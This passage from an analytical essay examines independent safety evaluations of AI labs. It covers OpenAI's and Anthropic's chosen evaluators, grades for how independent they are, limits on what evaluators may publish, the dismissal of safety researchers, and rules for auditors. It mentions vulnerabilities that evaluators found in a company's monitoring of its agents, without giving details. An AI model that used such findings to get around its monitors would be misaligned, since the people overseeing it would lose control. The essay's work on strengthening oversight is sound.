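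AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes a letter from more than 100 AI researchers, published the same day, that sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first requirement. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. It is also in talks with METR, which would use its own money and so reduce the financial conflict, though critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

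OpenAI's four evaluators can't get more than 2 for control either, since OpenAI invited them and no third party can enforce their access. Their grades for components and evidence are probably lower. An evaluator that doesn't disclose which models it uses for analysis gets at most 1 for components, and METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face traces would arguably rate a 0. Records that OpenAI supplies from its own systems get a 1 for evidence unless an outside witness holds hashes of them. Two easy changes would help. The evaluators could name their analysis models and use another developer's models for important checks, and OpenAI could deposit hashes of its records with an outside witness before each assessment starts.

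On the AAL scale, Apollo's assessment comes closest to AAL-2. Six people will spend four months with training data, monitoring records and some of OpenAI's researchers, though they are looking at only one kind of risk. Transluce's six weeks of work on selected material are closer to AAL-1. METR may see a great deal of a single training run and sets its own priorities within it, but that isn't an audit of the company. Goodfire has deep access to model internals, but it is helping OpenAI debug its models rather than checking OpenAI's claims. Accenture's access could go beyond AAL-2 if Anthropic keeps its promise, but it still wouldn't qualify for AAL-3, which requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

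### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's critics say that this access is nowhere near an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

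OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time. It also has reasons for caution, since AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators may already receive far more than most outsiders get. OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, unreleased versions of models and monitoring systems.

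Still, the critics are right about the promise, because an employee can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week and these evaluators mostly can't. The narrow scopes matter even more. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, and the Hugging Face incident exposed this kind of weakness. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to check whether it keeps its commitments, but in September it was still working out many of the details.

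### What evaluators may publish

Publication terms have varied a lot within a few months. In June, METR needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve its post about evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude.

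The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it would be more reasonable if Apollo could also demand the logs needed to settle the point. Instead, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

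In a pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study internal code and documentation on devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which suggests that deep access can reveal faults a company has missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose any redactions on their own.

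OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Future agreements should include a retest. Repeating a known attack is much less work than finding it, and the result could be stated in one sentence without revealing secrets.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI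 was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter from the three researchers to OpenAI's safety bodies. In it, they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

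OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons for not publishing personnel files.

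Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared. The later evidence is mixed. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but its scope is narrower than METR had proposed, and thezvi reports that all three researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

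Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who knows about a broken monitor now has cause to hesitate before telling an evaluator. Written rules on what staff may share would help, and so would a confidential channel to the evaluators that bypasses management. For audits at the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues recommend such protected channels and even rewards for whistleblowers.

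### Rules for auditors

Existing rules mostly cover who controls the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems (their policies and procedures for managing AI). According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard requires impartiality but doesn't mention shared components or the integrity of evidence. A certifier could therefore comply while using the same model as the company it certifies.

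New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence has the same gap. The EU's AI Act lets some providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and requires others to use a government-approved outside body. Using an outside body can raise the control grade from 1 to 3, but again does not determine the other two grades.

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a lenient assessor would face public criticism at most.

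None of these rules, as Ghanem and Al-Bander describe them, requires auditors to measure how well they detect faults. Financial auditing has a similar gap. The UK's accounting regulator reviewed the six largest firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. An AI auditor should therefore measure its own sensitivity and false-positive rate using planted faults, and always publish the two together.

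### Would competing auditors go easy on their clients?

Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, has proposed stricter rules under which a government would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet them. Developers who opted in would get some protection from liability, and a verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that such verifiers would compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, a bank could go to another. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might even prefer a verifier with minimal requirements,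 because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

A verifier paid by the developer it checks can have a financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose the verifier earns $1 million a year from the developer, and a critical report has a 30% chance of losing it the contract. The expected loss is $300,000 in the first year alone. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of leading to a fine of $745,000, which is what the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid, the expected fine is about $37,000. Losing a licence would be a much bigger threat, but only if somebody noticed the bad audit.

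The case for outside auditors is that the alternatives are also weak. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't replace audits, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Governments may lack the staff to do all the checks, and companies that check themselves have a poor record in other industries. Brundage and colleagues share some of Scholl's worries, and propose standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body that audits the auditors. They also call for urgent study of alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

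A regulator could assign auditors at random and still have them compete to improve their methods, although Scholl thinks random assignment would remove that competition. The regulator could plant faults, count how many each auditor finds, and give the better ones a larger share of the random assignments, so that they compete on detection instead of price. If three auditors found 18, 12 and 6 of 20 faults with equally few false alarms, they could get 50%, 33% and 17% of the work. Keeping the faults realistic and secret would be expensive and require the developers' cooperation, so this works better when audits are legally required than when developers opt in.

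Scholl's warning about false assurance would still apply to the reports. "We found no dangerous behaviour" can mean that two people prompted one model for three weeks, or that a large team had full access for years. Reports should present their conclusion alongside the assurance level, the three independence grades, and what the audit could not have detected.

### What internal audit can add

An internal audit team gets only grade 1 for control, and its managers can suppress its findings. But it has advantages that few outsiders will get soon. It works inside the company all year, knows which systems exist, and can read messages and question anyone without negotiating access. At OpenAI, for example, internal auditors could have asked why the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that other staff had already found.

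In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation, an internal team with separate components and attested logs does far better in the worst case than an outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family (51.6% against 8.9%). The figures depend on the values they chose, but the advice is sensible. A company that can't afford an outside audit can still have its internal auditors use another vendor's model, write simple programs for checks that don't need a model, and keep evidence that the audited team can't alter.

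For the office agent, internal auditors could plant bad drafts every week and test the gate after each software update, which an annual outside audit can't do. They should report to the board rather than to the managers who run the agent, so that managers embarrassed by a bad result can't keep it from the board. An outside auditor could then repeat a random sample of their tests. Suppose the internal team reports that reviewers stopped 95% of planted drafts, and the outside auditor plants 60 similar drafts. If the true rate is 95%, reviewers should miss about three, so 15 misses would give the customer good reason to doubt the internal results.
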